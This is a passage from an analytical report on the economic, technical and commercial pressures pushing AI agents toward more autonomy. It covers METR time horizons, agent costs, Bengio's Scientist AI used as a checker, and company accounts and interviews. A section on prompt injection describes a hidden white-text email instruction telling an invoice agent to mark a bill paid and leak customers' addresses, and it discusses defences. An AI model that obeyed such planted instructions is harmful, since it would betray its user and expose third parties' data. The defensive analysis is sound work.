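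Most of these remedies make reviews take more effort, and the paper acknowledges early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. Companies that sell agents therefore have little reason to add these remedies unless customers ask for them or the law requires them. The argument explains why oversight may decay if nobody maintains it, but hospitals and airlines pay for training and shifts because they have to, and they could do the same for the people who oversee agents.

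### Competition and the division of the gains

Competition could push a firm to drop human approvals even if its managers would rather keep them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) argues that rivalry between companies and between countries selects for more autonomous AI, and that only global coordination can stop it. If one firm removes its reviewers and cuts its prices, others have to follow or lose business, although all of them might be better off if everyone kept the reviewers.

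Competition pushes firms to remove human reviewers only if the savings come before the losses. This is the case in high-speed trading, where a slow firm loses money every day and disastrous errors are rare. But an accountancy firm whose agent files wrong tax returns may lose clients within a year, so competition favours firms that keep their reviewers. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, though he thinks the pressure to adopt them will always exist. People who see AI as a normal technology give these constraints more weight.

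Economists have also modelled what an economy gains from autonomy. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023, revised 2025) starts with people who differ in how much they know. Each person faces problems of varying difficulty, solves the ones she can, and can ask someone more knowledgeable for help with the rest, which takes the helper's time. Firms therefore give routine work to less knowledgeable people and keep experts for the problems the others can't solve.

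The model then adds AI agents that all have the same level of knowledge. Autonomous agents can do the routine work or give advice, while non-autonomous ones can only advise. Total output is always higher with autonomous AI, but the least knowledgeable people do better with AI that only advises. The most knowledgeable people do better with autonomous AI.

Suppose a junior employee can solve 30% of the problems she meets and the AI can solve 85%. If the AI can only advise, its help raises her to 85%. That help is nearly free, because the model assumes plentiful computing power, much of which would otherwise sit idle. If the AI can also work alone, it competes with her for routine work, and its advice becomes more expensive because it could be producing something instead. Experts gain from the same change, because AI can do the routine work and bring them only the hard cases.

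The result on output follows almost directly from the model's assumptions. As in Gwern's proof, an autonomous agent can do everything an adviser can and more. The model also has no harmful errors, monitoring costs or losses to outsiders, so the result shows how strong the incentive towards autonomy is when autonomy is safe. The finding about who gains is more informative, because it implies that many workers would have an economic reason to support limits on autonomy even if agents never made a mistake. Those limits would reduce total output, and Ide and Talamàs leave the size of that trade-off for future research.

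Quispe and Xu's economic model accounts for human review. An agent writes code in a language its user doesn't know, and the code is worth nothing unless she can specify the job and verify the result. They also summarise work by Catalini and colleagues (2026), who argue that as the cost of having machines do work falls, people's limited capacity to check that work becomes the scarce resource.

Data from 5,346 programmers on GitHub fit the idea that people delegate work they couldn't easily do themselves. In the month they first used Claude Code, the average number of programming languages they worked in rose by 2.5, from 0.9. Some of them probably installed it because they had just started a project in an unfamiliar language, so the tool may not have caused the whole increase. But delegation seems most attractive where users have the least experience, which is probably also where they are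 worst at catching errors. People's limited capacity to check work could keep them in charge of what agents do, or it could lead them to accept work they haven't really checked.

### Many bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questions the assumption that very capable AI has to be a single agent. He proposes "comprehensive AI services", in which many systems each perform a bounded task and together cover everything a general intelligence could do, including developing new services. None of these systems needs a lasting goal of its own.

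For the shop, one service could list overdue accounts, another could draft reminders, and a third could check the amounts. None would aim to reduce late payments, so none would have a reason to threaten a customer. According to Gwern, Drexler's report argues that such narrow systems will outcompete agents economically despite the advantages of agency.

Models have moved away from Drexler's picture of bounded services, since the same general model now writes code, drafts letters and plans trips. Deployment looks closer to that picture, because companies often give a general model one job, a few tools and limited permissions. They have an economic reason to keep doing so, since a bounded service is easier to test, price and replace.

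But bounded services don't necessarily keep people involved. If each service passes its output to the next and the last one sends the email, the shop has automated its debt collection from end to end. The chain has high autonomy even though no part pursues a complex goal. Drexler's proposal is therefore an argument against one kind of agent, but it is compatible with a large drift towards autonomy.

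### A predictor without goals

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to build very capable AI that isn't an agent. Bengio and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and the pursuit of goals, and argue that dangerous agency requires all three. Their "Scientist AI" would be intelligent but have no goals and very little ability to act.

Scientist AI combines a world model, which proposes theories that could explain the data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. It keeps no memory from one question to the next. Its training rewards it for matching the data, never for what happens in the world after it answers. Each well-posed question also has only one correct probability, so the system has no room to choose an answer based on how it would affect people.

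Goals might still emerge by accident. Bengio and colleagues reply that the method favours short theories, because every extra bit of description halves a theory's initial probability. A hidden agenda that takes ten bits to describe makes a theory 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, times less probable at the start. A longer theory can still overcome this penalty if it predicts the data much better. Bengio and colleagues expect a hidden agenda to make predictions worse, but they say the threat needs more research.

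In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio adds that predictors with agency make up an exponentially small share of all possible predictors. Training doesn't pick a predictor at random, so the argument also has to show that training doesn't lead towards agency. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), from Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, tries to show this formally. Its predictor learns from statements labelled with their source and context, so that "someone wrote this" remains separate from "this is true".

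### Wrapping a predictor in an agent

The obvious reply is that anyone can turn such a predictor into an agent. A short program can query it for the action most likely to achieve a goal, carry out that action, add the result to the next query and repeat. The program supplies the memory, the goal and the ability to act that the designers left out. A model trained as an amplifier can be turned into an agent in the same way.

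A short essay, *Tools want to become agents*, suggests that an AI tool might itself recommend that its user let it act autonomously. If she asks for the best plan using all her resources, those resources include the AI, so the best plan may be to let it act. She can still refuse, but she would be rejecting the option the tool rates best.

Bengio and colleagues accept that people could wrap the system in this way, deliberately or by accident. They also acknowledge that asking it for plans could bring back some of the dangers of agents, because a plan that is likely to succeed may include harmful steps. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* likewise says its guarantees don't prevent anyone from using the predictor inside an agent. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critical essay, argues that the project, if successful, would run into the same alignment failures as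 agentic AI.

The answer is to wrap the predictor deliberately and use it as a check. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a design in which a separate program holds the goal, makes the plan and proposes actions, such as installing a software patch. The predictor estimates the likely consequences, and the system allows the action only if the risk is within limits that people set in advance. Bengio and colleagues add that the checker must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, and that laws and security measures must deal with people who build agents without a checker.

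This answers the worry about hidden goals better than the worry about autonomy. If the predictor is honest, it won't help an agent conceal a dangerous plan. But a cheap and reliable checker also gives people a reason to require their own approval less often. In the shop example, suppose an automatic check costs almost nothing and catches 80% of errors. The rate of errors reaching the owner falls from 2% to 0.4%, so her own approval is worth its cost only when an error would lose more than $156.25, up from $31.25. The errors the checker misses are probably also harder for her to spot, which would raise the break-even loss further. If Scientist AI works as a guardrail, it could make autonomous agents both safer and more common.

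### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that developers should refuse to build the most autonomous agents. They rank systems by how much of a program's behaviour the model controls. At the lowest level, the program only prints the model's output. At successively higher levels, the model chooses which path the program takes, which tool to use and how, and which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code.

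One review of the benefits and risks that other writers and vendors attribute to agents concluded that risks to people grow as users give up control. An agent can build on a wrong answer over several steps, while a chatbot's wrong answer is a single mistake. An outsider who hijacks an agent can also use it to extract private data. The review found that benefits grow too, since a more autonomous system needs less guidance. Its preference for "semi-autonomous" systems, which leave people some control, therefore depends on a judgement that the worst harms, including loss of life, outweigh the additional convenience.

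It is unclear which systems the proposal would rule out. The paper defines full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints". Coding agents write and run new code every day, so they seem to belong at the top of the scale. But an agent that can only change files in a sealed test environment has constraints, so the definition doesn't cover it. Whether an agent is fully autonomous under this definition depends on what actions it can take. The person deploying the agent controls this, so a rule against *developing* such systems would be difficult to apply to the model alone.

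Karnofsky's view of races also applies to what the argument says developers should do. He thought that someone willing to release an unsafe agent to gain power would ignore warnings, so others would need security measures to stop them. A ban would need similar enforcement. Even a well-enforced ban would not prevent most of the changes described in this section, because a shop owner who stops approving her reminders gives up control even if her agent never writes code.

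## What capability and cost measurements show about technical pressure

People have more reason to let agents work unsupervised if the agents make fewer mistakes on long jobs and cost less to run. Researchers can measure both, and both are improving fast. But most of the measurements use well-defined tasks with checkable answers, and agents do much worse on ordinary work.

### What lets an agent work for longer

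The models that ran AutoGPT in 2023 rarely recovered from a mistake. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models on whole tasks, such as fixing a bug. The model works through many steps and earns a reward if a program finds that the final result works. Text written by people mostly leaves out the false starts, but a model that learns from its own attempts makes errors and earns more reward when it recovers from them, so a person no longer has to catch every mistake. This works best where a program can check the answer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

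Memory lets agents work on longer jobs. A model can take in only so much text at once (its context window), and a long job fills that space. Agents now summarise their earlier work as the window fills and keep notes in files they can read in later sessions, so the shop owner doesn't have to explain every morning which customers may pay late. Lassiter and Bent treat consistency across memory, context and intent as a separate dimension of agents, which they call temporal coherence. This consistency matters because an agent can do each step well and still lose track of what the job was for. Notes can also preserve a mistake, which then affects every later session.

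Computer and browser control expands the actions a model can take. The model receives a picture of the screen and returns clicks and keystrokes, so it can operate software that has no interface for other programs. Without this control, a person has to copy the model's results into that software by hand.

Tool standards reduce the work of connecting agents to tools. The best known is the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in 2024. A company that describes its tool once in the protocol's format can offer it to any agent that supports the format. Connecting five agents to ten tools one by one takes 50 pieces of software, while a shared standard needs about 15, one for each agent and each tool. The agent still has to use the tools well. Lassiter and Bent describe one test that also counts an agent as correct if it makes no call when none is needed, and another that deducts a full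 point for misusing a tool and half a point for ignoring a better one.

Systems that divide work among several agents can handle more information than fits in one context window and do several things at once. A lead agent splits the job, starts helpers with their own context windows and combines their results. One helper may also check another's work, which a person would otherwise have to do. Agents can therefore do more work unsupervised, but the division helps less when each step depends on the last. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the research group METR, counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem, is closer to what METR means by a long task.

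### METR's time horizons

To measure a time horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks, which mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. METR then runs a model with tools on each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the task's length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. When agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people.

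*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the time-horizon measure and found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The horizon has grown faster since the paper was published.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
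| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | about a work week | not given |

The first four rows come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which revised earlier estimates using a larger set of tasks. The fifth comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The last comes from a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), as reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal doesn't state the success rate for GPT-6 Astra, but METR's usual headline figure is 50%. He reports that horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year. In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026 and an 80th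 percentile of about 40. If a work week is 40 hours, progress has been close to her 80th percentile.

People who delegate a job usually want a better than 50% chance of success, which means the task has to be shorter than the model's 50% horizon. How much shorter depends on how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and its odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. For an 80% chance of success, or odds of four to one, the task can be only a quarter as long, or 10 hours. For a 99% chance, or odds of 99 to one, it can be only about 24 minutes long. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

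Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates the 80% time horizon of the newest models by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into METR's units. He gets 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September 2026. That seems high beside a 50% horizon of about a work week, since it would mean that the success rate hardly falls as tasks get longer until it drops sharply. Naam presents the figure as an example of how far such extrapolations can go wrong.

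### How far to trust the trend

METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable on the task set it used until the November update. That set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. According to Faisal, most of the human times in the new set are still estimates.

The results also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its task set in January, its horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, though the models themselves had not changed. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting an error in its statistical model had lowered recent horizon estimates by up to 20%.

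The estimated growth rate of AI time horizons is more robust than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons rose by 28–47% when the analysis accounted for people's failed attempts, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

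*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) questions whether equal multiples of the time horizon represent equal progress. Using the same 228 tasks, Fithian found that difficulty for AI barely rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The models from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet crossed the easier range, so some of the rapid growth in those years may reflect how little the difficulty of the tasks rose, but this doesn't explain the growth since then.

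A larger dispute is about what the horizon means outside the test. METR lets the agent work within limits on time and tokens without anyone approving its actions. A long horizon therefore shows what a model can do unsupervised, but not whether an employer would let it work that way, which any deployment overhang also depends on.

The tasks are also tidier than the work in most jobs. METR makes them self-contained and compares the agent with someone who has little background knowledge, such as a new hire, because an experienced employee would often be much faster. It has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and score substantially lower when their work is judged as a whole instead of by an automatic test.

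METR added some tasks requiring judgement in November. In one, models designed tests of AI that METR's staff might use in their own research, and the staff found none of the tests good enough. Faisal reports some progress, since Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" while every model had been "clearly below the bar" a year before. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found something similar at the research group Epoch AI, which tried six models on its own work. None met its standard for employees, not even the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index.

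### Errors that add up and errors that agents repair

Long tasks are hard partly because small errors accumulate. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it gets all *n* steps right with probability *p*<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

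An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would finish a 100-step job without an error only about a third of the time. Cutting its error rate from 1% to 0.1% would let it do a 1,000-step job with about the same chance of success. This helps explain how horizons can grow so fast while models seem to improve only a little at each step.

The independence assumption fails when real agents notice and repair their errors. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 1% of steps but fixes nine out of ten before they do damage. Only 0.1% of steps then leave a lasting error, and the chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%, even though the agent makes mistakes at the same rate. Repairs take extra steps, but on a computer those are often cheap.

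An agent can repair an error only if something reveals it while there is still time to act. A program that won't run produces an error message, so the agent can try again. But if the invoice agent misreads a $1,200 payment as $200, the accounts may still look plausible, and it will email the customer about the other $1,000. It can't unsend that email. Self-repair therefore increases autonomy most in software, and much less in work where an error goes unnoticed until someone complains.

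Errors can also depend on one another, which makes them harder to fix. If an agent misunderstands the job at the start, every later step may follow correctly from the wrong idea. METR's results suggest that failure often depends on the particular model and task, not only on chance. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, an agent making six attempts at each task would have always succeeded or always failed on only about 3% of tasks.

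This clustering is useful to someone deciding what to delegate if she can tell the tasks apart. She can then hand over the tasks the agent always gets right, even though its average success rate is 50%. Running the agent again helps with tasks it sometimes gets right, but not with those it always fails. If she can't tell which tasks are which, she has to check everything.

### Research tasks that staff hand to agents

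Records of actual delegation are less artificial than benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated how often the company's agents finished research tasks that its staff had given them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, the estimated completion rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

The average hides large differences between tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) contrasts agents' 79% success rate on tasks that involved monitoring training runs with their 25% success rate on tasks that involved writing code to serve models. Monitoring probably suits agents because a training run produces a steady stream of numbers that they can compare with what they expect. Code that serves models has to be fast as well as correct, and it has to fit into a large existing system. Monitoring is also natural work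 for an always-on agent, so this result points towards a shift in initiative as well as autonomy. But if an agent misses one failing run in five, a person still has to check the runs.

The models may have improved more or less than the doubling since March suggests. Researchers may have learned which tasks to keep for themselves, which would raise the success rate even with the same model. Or they may have handed over harder tasks of the same length, which would lower it. A task that an agent finishes after one correction presumably doesn't count as unaided, though delegating it may still save several hours of work.

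These results are far below METR's. An agent that completes slightly under half of two-to-four-hour tasks has a 50% horizon of perhaps three hours, compared with about 40 hours on METR's tasks. Naam finds a wider gap at 80% success. Faisal reports that Naam estimates horizons of about 16 minutes for real work at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating METR's trend to the same models gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam concludes that forecasts based on the trend badly overstate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is widening.

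He also answers several objections, one of which is that some of the assigned tasks may be impossible. Suppose nobody could complete 15% of the tasks, because the data are missing or the idea doesn't work. An agent would then have to succeed at 94% of the possible tasks to succeed at 80% of all tasks. With the curve from the earlier illustration, that makes the 80% horizon four times shorter. Impossible tasks could therefore explain part of a 33-fold gap, but other differences, such as missing context and untidy goals, would have to explain the rest.

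Both sets of numbers can be right because they measure different things. METR's tasks measure models' progress on well-specified work, while OpenAI's records show how much of the work at one unusually well-equipped company is well specified. OpenAI's records matter more for predicting how long people will leave an agent alone next month. For the longer run, the doubling between March and October is evidence that models are also getting better at messy work.

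### The price of a long run

Agents that work for hours use a lot of computing power. OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen reported that some used up to $23,000. Few employers would pay that much for most of their staff.

Prices are falling quickly, however. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In its example, over less than 18 months from January 2025, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold, from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents. At 13-fold a year, it would have fallen about 47-fold in 18 months.

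If the cost of agent runs fell at the average rate, a day's work that costs $2,400 now would cost about $185 in a year and $14 in two, for the same work done to the same standard. People who move to the newest model and give it longer jobs would save much less. If the longest tasks agents can do grow tenfold in a year, as on METR's trend, and cost rises in proportion, the longest runs would cost only about 23% less after that year.

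The cost of a run can also rise faster than its length, because an agent may reread its earlier work at each step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens and the agent rereads everything, it would read about 5 million tokens over 100 steps and about 500 million over 1,000 steps. The actual increase in cost is smaller, because summaries shorten the history and providers charge less for text the model has already processed. Still, the cost of a short benchmark answer is a poor guide to the cost of a long run.

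Lower model prices may increase the use of always-on agents more than the use of agents for long jobs. Suppose the shop's agent checks the mailbox every ten minutes, or 144 times a day, at five cents a check. That costs $7.20 a day, and most checks find nothing, so the owner might reasonably prefer to start the agent herself. After a 13-fold fall in price, the checks cost 55 cents a day, and she may leave it running. Low prices also make it affordable to have a second agent check the first. They don't reduce the loss from a wrong payment, and they do little to reduce the time a person needs to review a payment.

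### Instructions hidden in what agents read

A test that includes no attacks can miss failures that someone causes on purpose. Language models receive their user's instructions and the material they're working on as one stream of text, and they can't reliably tell the two apart. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in a web page, document or email, hoping an agent will follow them. A customer of the shop could add a line to an email in white type, which the owner wouldn't see but the agent would read, telling the agent to mark his invoice as paid and send him the other customers' addresses.

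*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 30 experts in Valencia in March 2026. It names prompt injection among the threats that grow as people give agents more permissions. It also warns that one manipulated agent can cause failures in others that depend on it, and that a supervisor may see only the final output and miss the decisive event in an earlier tool call. The workshop collected expert judgement and didn't measure how often attacks succeed.

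The features that let AI agents work for longer also give attackers more to exploit. A browsing agent reads pages that anyone can write. Memory can carry a planted instruction into later sessions, and a shared tool standard makes it easy to add a tool that nobody has vetted.

Average success rates offer little reassurance against attackers, who choose the wording and can keep trying. If an agent obeys only one malicious email in 1,000, an attacker who sends 1,000 has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming the attempts are independent. If ordinary mistakes occurred at the same 0.1% rate per step, a 100-step job would be fairly safe.

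Training can make models harder to fool, but the dependable defences mostly restrict what the agent can do. The owner can let the agent read customers' emails but not send anything, or let it send only a fixed reminder to addresses already in her accounts. She can also require her approval for any message that contains customer data. Each measure limits the damage even when the model is fooled, but also removes some of the autonomy that a more capable model would otherwise make attractive.

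## What company accounts, interviews and surveys show about commercial pressure

An AI company that charges by usage earns more when its customers lift such restrictions and let an agent run. It also chooses the default settings, so its pricing could affect how much autonomy people give AI even if models stopped improving. Buyers need an agent to save more than it costs to run and supervise, and their employees may not want to hand over their work.

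### Who pays for a long run

Providers mostly charge by usage, where the customer pays for the tokens the model reads and writes, or by subscription, where she pays a fixed monthly price, often with a limit on use. In an invented example, an hour of agent work costs the provider $3 in computing power. If it charges $5 an hour for usage, each extra hour adds $2 of profit. If the customer has a $100 monthly subscription instead, the provider makes $70 when she runs the agent for 10 hours in a month and loses $20 when she runs it for 40.

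Customers have the opposite incentives. Someone who pays by usage may hesitate to start a long run that could fail, while a subscriber who hasn't reached her usage limit pays nothing extra to try. A flat subscription therefore encourages people to delegate and gives the provider a reason to restrain them.

Anthropic's accounts, published in October 2026 before a planned share listing, show that the heaviest users of its agent, Claude Code, spend far more than customers who don't use it. GeekPark's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the filing, reports that business users on the Claude Enterprise plan who did not use Claude Code spent under $75 a month on average, while the top 5% of those who did spent about 20 times as much. The gap between typical users in the two groups is smaller, because these figures compare the average non-user with the heaviest users.

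Under usage-based pricing, though, a provider can also earn well from customers who stay closely involved, because people can use many tokens without giving up control. In its 2026 usage data, Anthropic found that the kinds of output for which users left more to Claude tended to use more tokens (a correlation of 0.68). But work conversations on tasks from the best-paid third of occupations also used about twice as many tokens as those on tasks from the worst-paid third. Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn in the better-paid group, and users took 1.53 times as many turns, so longer exchanges accounted for more of the extra tokens than longer answers did.

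### Anthropic's revenue and its $895 billion of commitments

GeekPark gives Anthropic's revenue by type of pricing.

| Period | Usage-based | Subscriptions | Subscription share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $3.80 billion | $0.79 billion | 17% |
| First half of 2026 | $13.06 billion | $3.22 billion | 20% |

Four-fifths of Anthropic's revenue is tied to usage, so the company has a strong interest in long agent runs. But the table doesn't show how much of that revenue comes from agents, because companies also pay by usage for simple chatbots and document sorting. Subscriptions, which include business and personal plans, have grown slightly as a share of revenue.

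Anthropic also reports net revenue retention of about 900%, according to GeekPark, meaning that customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much in total, after accounting for those who left or cut back. The figure excludes individual subscribers, because a fixed price doesn't show whether they are using more or less. Anthropic counts computing power for free users as a marketing expense, and GeekPark argues that the aim is for developers to try Claude themselves and then persuade their employers to buy it. If so, Anthropic can benefit from serving users who cost more than they pay.

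The November update to the filing shows that Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17 billion in the third, but a $974 million operating profit turned into a $567 million operating loss (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Anthropic mainly blamed computing power bought on short-term contracts, which costs much more than long-term capacity. It also cited $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations, without which it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

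The loss is therefore poor evidence that long runs lose money, though it does suggest a limit on the incentive. A provider that has to rent scarce computing power at a high price gains from an extra hour of agent work only if the customer pays more than that hour costs.

Long-term spending commitments give AI providers a strong reason to fill their data centres with agents' work. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. It owes that money whether or not customers use the capacity, and idle capacity earns nothing. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time.

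Falling prices add to this pressure. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reports Anthropic's claim that its Opus 5.5 model cut customers' cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5. If Anthropic's revenue per task fell by the same amount, customers would have to delegate 67% more tasks to keep its revenue level.

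Anthropic also wants autonomous AI for its own use. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing to mean that Anthropic's business plan centers on building AI that improves AI, and that the company warns it will lose to rivals if it doesn't achieve this. This plan gives Anthropic a reason to build more autonomous agents even if most customers prefer supervised ones.

These numbers are more trustworthy than marketing claims because companies face legal penalties for misleading investors. But they come from one company, which relies heavily on business customers and chooses which measures to highlight. According to GeekPark, Anthropic doesn't report how many daily or monthly users it has, so readers can't tell from the filing how many people delegate work.

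### Features that start the work

Providers influence delegation partly by where they put agents. Anthropic offers Cowork in the same desktop app as its chatbot, so someone who came to ask a question can hand over a task without installing anything else.

Some features also start work before the user asks. *Unprompted*, an essay on AI and human agency, describes OpenAI's Pulse, which does research overnight using a person's chats, memory and connected calendar, then shows them a set of cards in the morning. OpenAI introduced Pulse in September 2025 with the aim of making progress happen "even when you are not asking".

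Pulse lets the system take the initiative, but only to prepare things for the user to read. It contacts nobody. The essay predicts that later agents will find people the user ought to know and write to them in the user's voice. That would be a much larger change, because a message to a stranger is hard to take back. Pulse is also hard to explain as a way to sell tokens, since subscribers pay the same whether or not it runs, and OpenAI pays for research they may never open. OpenAI more likely wants to make opening the app a habit.

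Providers also control how approvals work. In November 2026 the technology site Paktechstan reported that Anthropic had launched Claude Ship, which lets agents review, fix and approve code changes. Programmers normally approve each other's changes, but a team that relies on Claude Ship could release code that no person has read.

Shopping gives providers a different incentive. When OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in 2025, merchants paid a fee on each completed sale and users confirmed every order. A company paid this way loses the fee whenever a user changes her mind at the confirmation screen. It may want to remove that screen for routine purchases, unless refunds and disputes over unwanted goods would cost more than the extra sales bring in.

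Business customers can push providers towards more control. Anthropic's *Agents you can coach* (2026) promotes the use of Claude at Asana, which makes software for organizing work. It presents Asana's agents as teammates with limited roles, shared memory and work that everyone can see. The page is weak evidence of how well the agents work, but it shows that Anthropic expects limits and visibility to help sell them.

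### What 58 companies did with Claude

Anthropic's *Working with AI* study drew on 66 interviews at 58 companies, including law firms, manufacturers and startups built around AI. Huxiu's Chinese account of the study, *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), breaks down the uses for which interviewees described a benefit. Of these, 55% raised the company's output and 19% cut costs. Only 7% directly benefited employees, and 1% gave them more time off.

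Two-thirds of the companies had hired less because of AI, but only two had eliminated jobs and laid people off because of automation. Nine had cut contracts for outsourced work such as software development and customer service. A company also needs fewer new people if AI makes each employee faster, so less hiring doesn't by itself show a shift to autonomous agents. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that human resources executives see companies avoiding hiring and merging roles more than laying people off. It also reports that employment grew by 10% in the two years after firms adopted business AI, though this may be because growing firms are more likely to buy it.

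When management imposed automation, the employees it depended on often resisted. One company introduced an AI tool for approving documents, hoping to double each reviewer's output and cut the next year's hiring needs by more than 90%. Some reviewers got their time down to two minutes per document, while others still took over ten. Management struggled to persuade people to accept twice the workload and considered offering gift cards for speed. Rewarding speed might have worked, but it also encourages reviewers to approve documents they have barely read.

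Companies also need experts to write an agent's instructions and judge its work, but one employee told the interviewers that cooperating would be like building his own coffin. Five companies had dismissed staff who firmly refused to use AI. Elsewhere, managers began the day with AI-written reports on each person's workload and errors, and could question someone about a slow hour.

Employees also automated work on their own initiative. A chemical plant quality inspector with no programming experience used Claude to build software that monitors filtration rates. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 80% of roughly 100 such programs automated manual tasks and the rest replaced existing software. Some employees kept quiet about what they had automated. A legal assistant told two partners that his method was a trade secret, and one executive discovered that staff were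 hiding the ten hours a week they saved so they could walk their dogs. Employers may therefore underestimate how much work AI is doing, and they can't supervise agents they don't know about.

The uses interviewees valued most tended to involve reorganizing work. At a construction company, project managers used to phone every site each morning and compile the answers into a report for clients. An agent has taken over this whole task, which leaves the managers time to discuss more important problems with those clients, work that depends on trust.

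An AI-based startup went much further, spending 90% of its operating budget on tokens and 10% on people. Its chief operating officer saw little need to hire for back-office work. Such cases show what is possible, but not how common it is. Anthropic chose a varied set of companies from among its own customers, so firms that had tried Claude and given it up could not be included. Anonymity may have made people more candid with Anthropic, but it also prevents outsiders from checking their accounts.

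### What frequent users expect

In a 2026 survey, Anthropic asked Claude users what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own, now and in 12 months. Close to six in ten chose a higher range for the following year, and over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks by then.

The expected increase was about the same across occupations, experience levels and country income levels. Software engineers and construction managers do very different work, so this suggests that many people were extrapolating from a general impression of AI progress rather than forecasting for their own jobs. The question was also about what AI could do, which may differ from what an employer or client will allow.

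The people who delegated most were more optimistic than others, most clearly about pay and their chances of finding a new job. This held when Anthropic accounted for how long people had used Claude, but enthusiasts may simply delegate more. The survey also left out anyone with fewer than five sessions in the study period, which would exclude many who had tried delegating and been disappointed. Only 10% of respondents thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, while over a third put the chance that a junior colleague would lose theirs above 60%.

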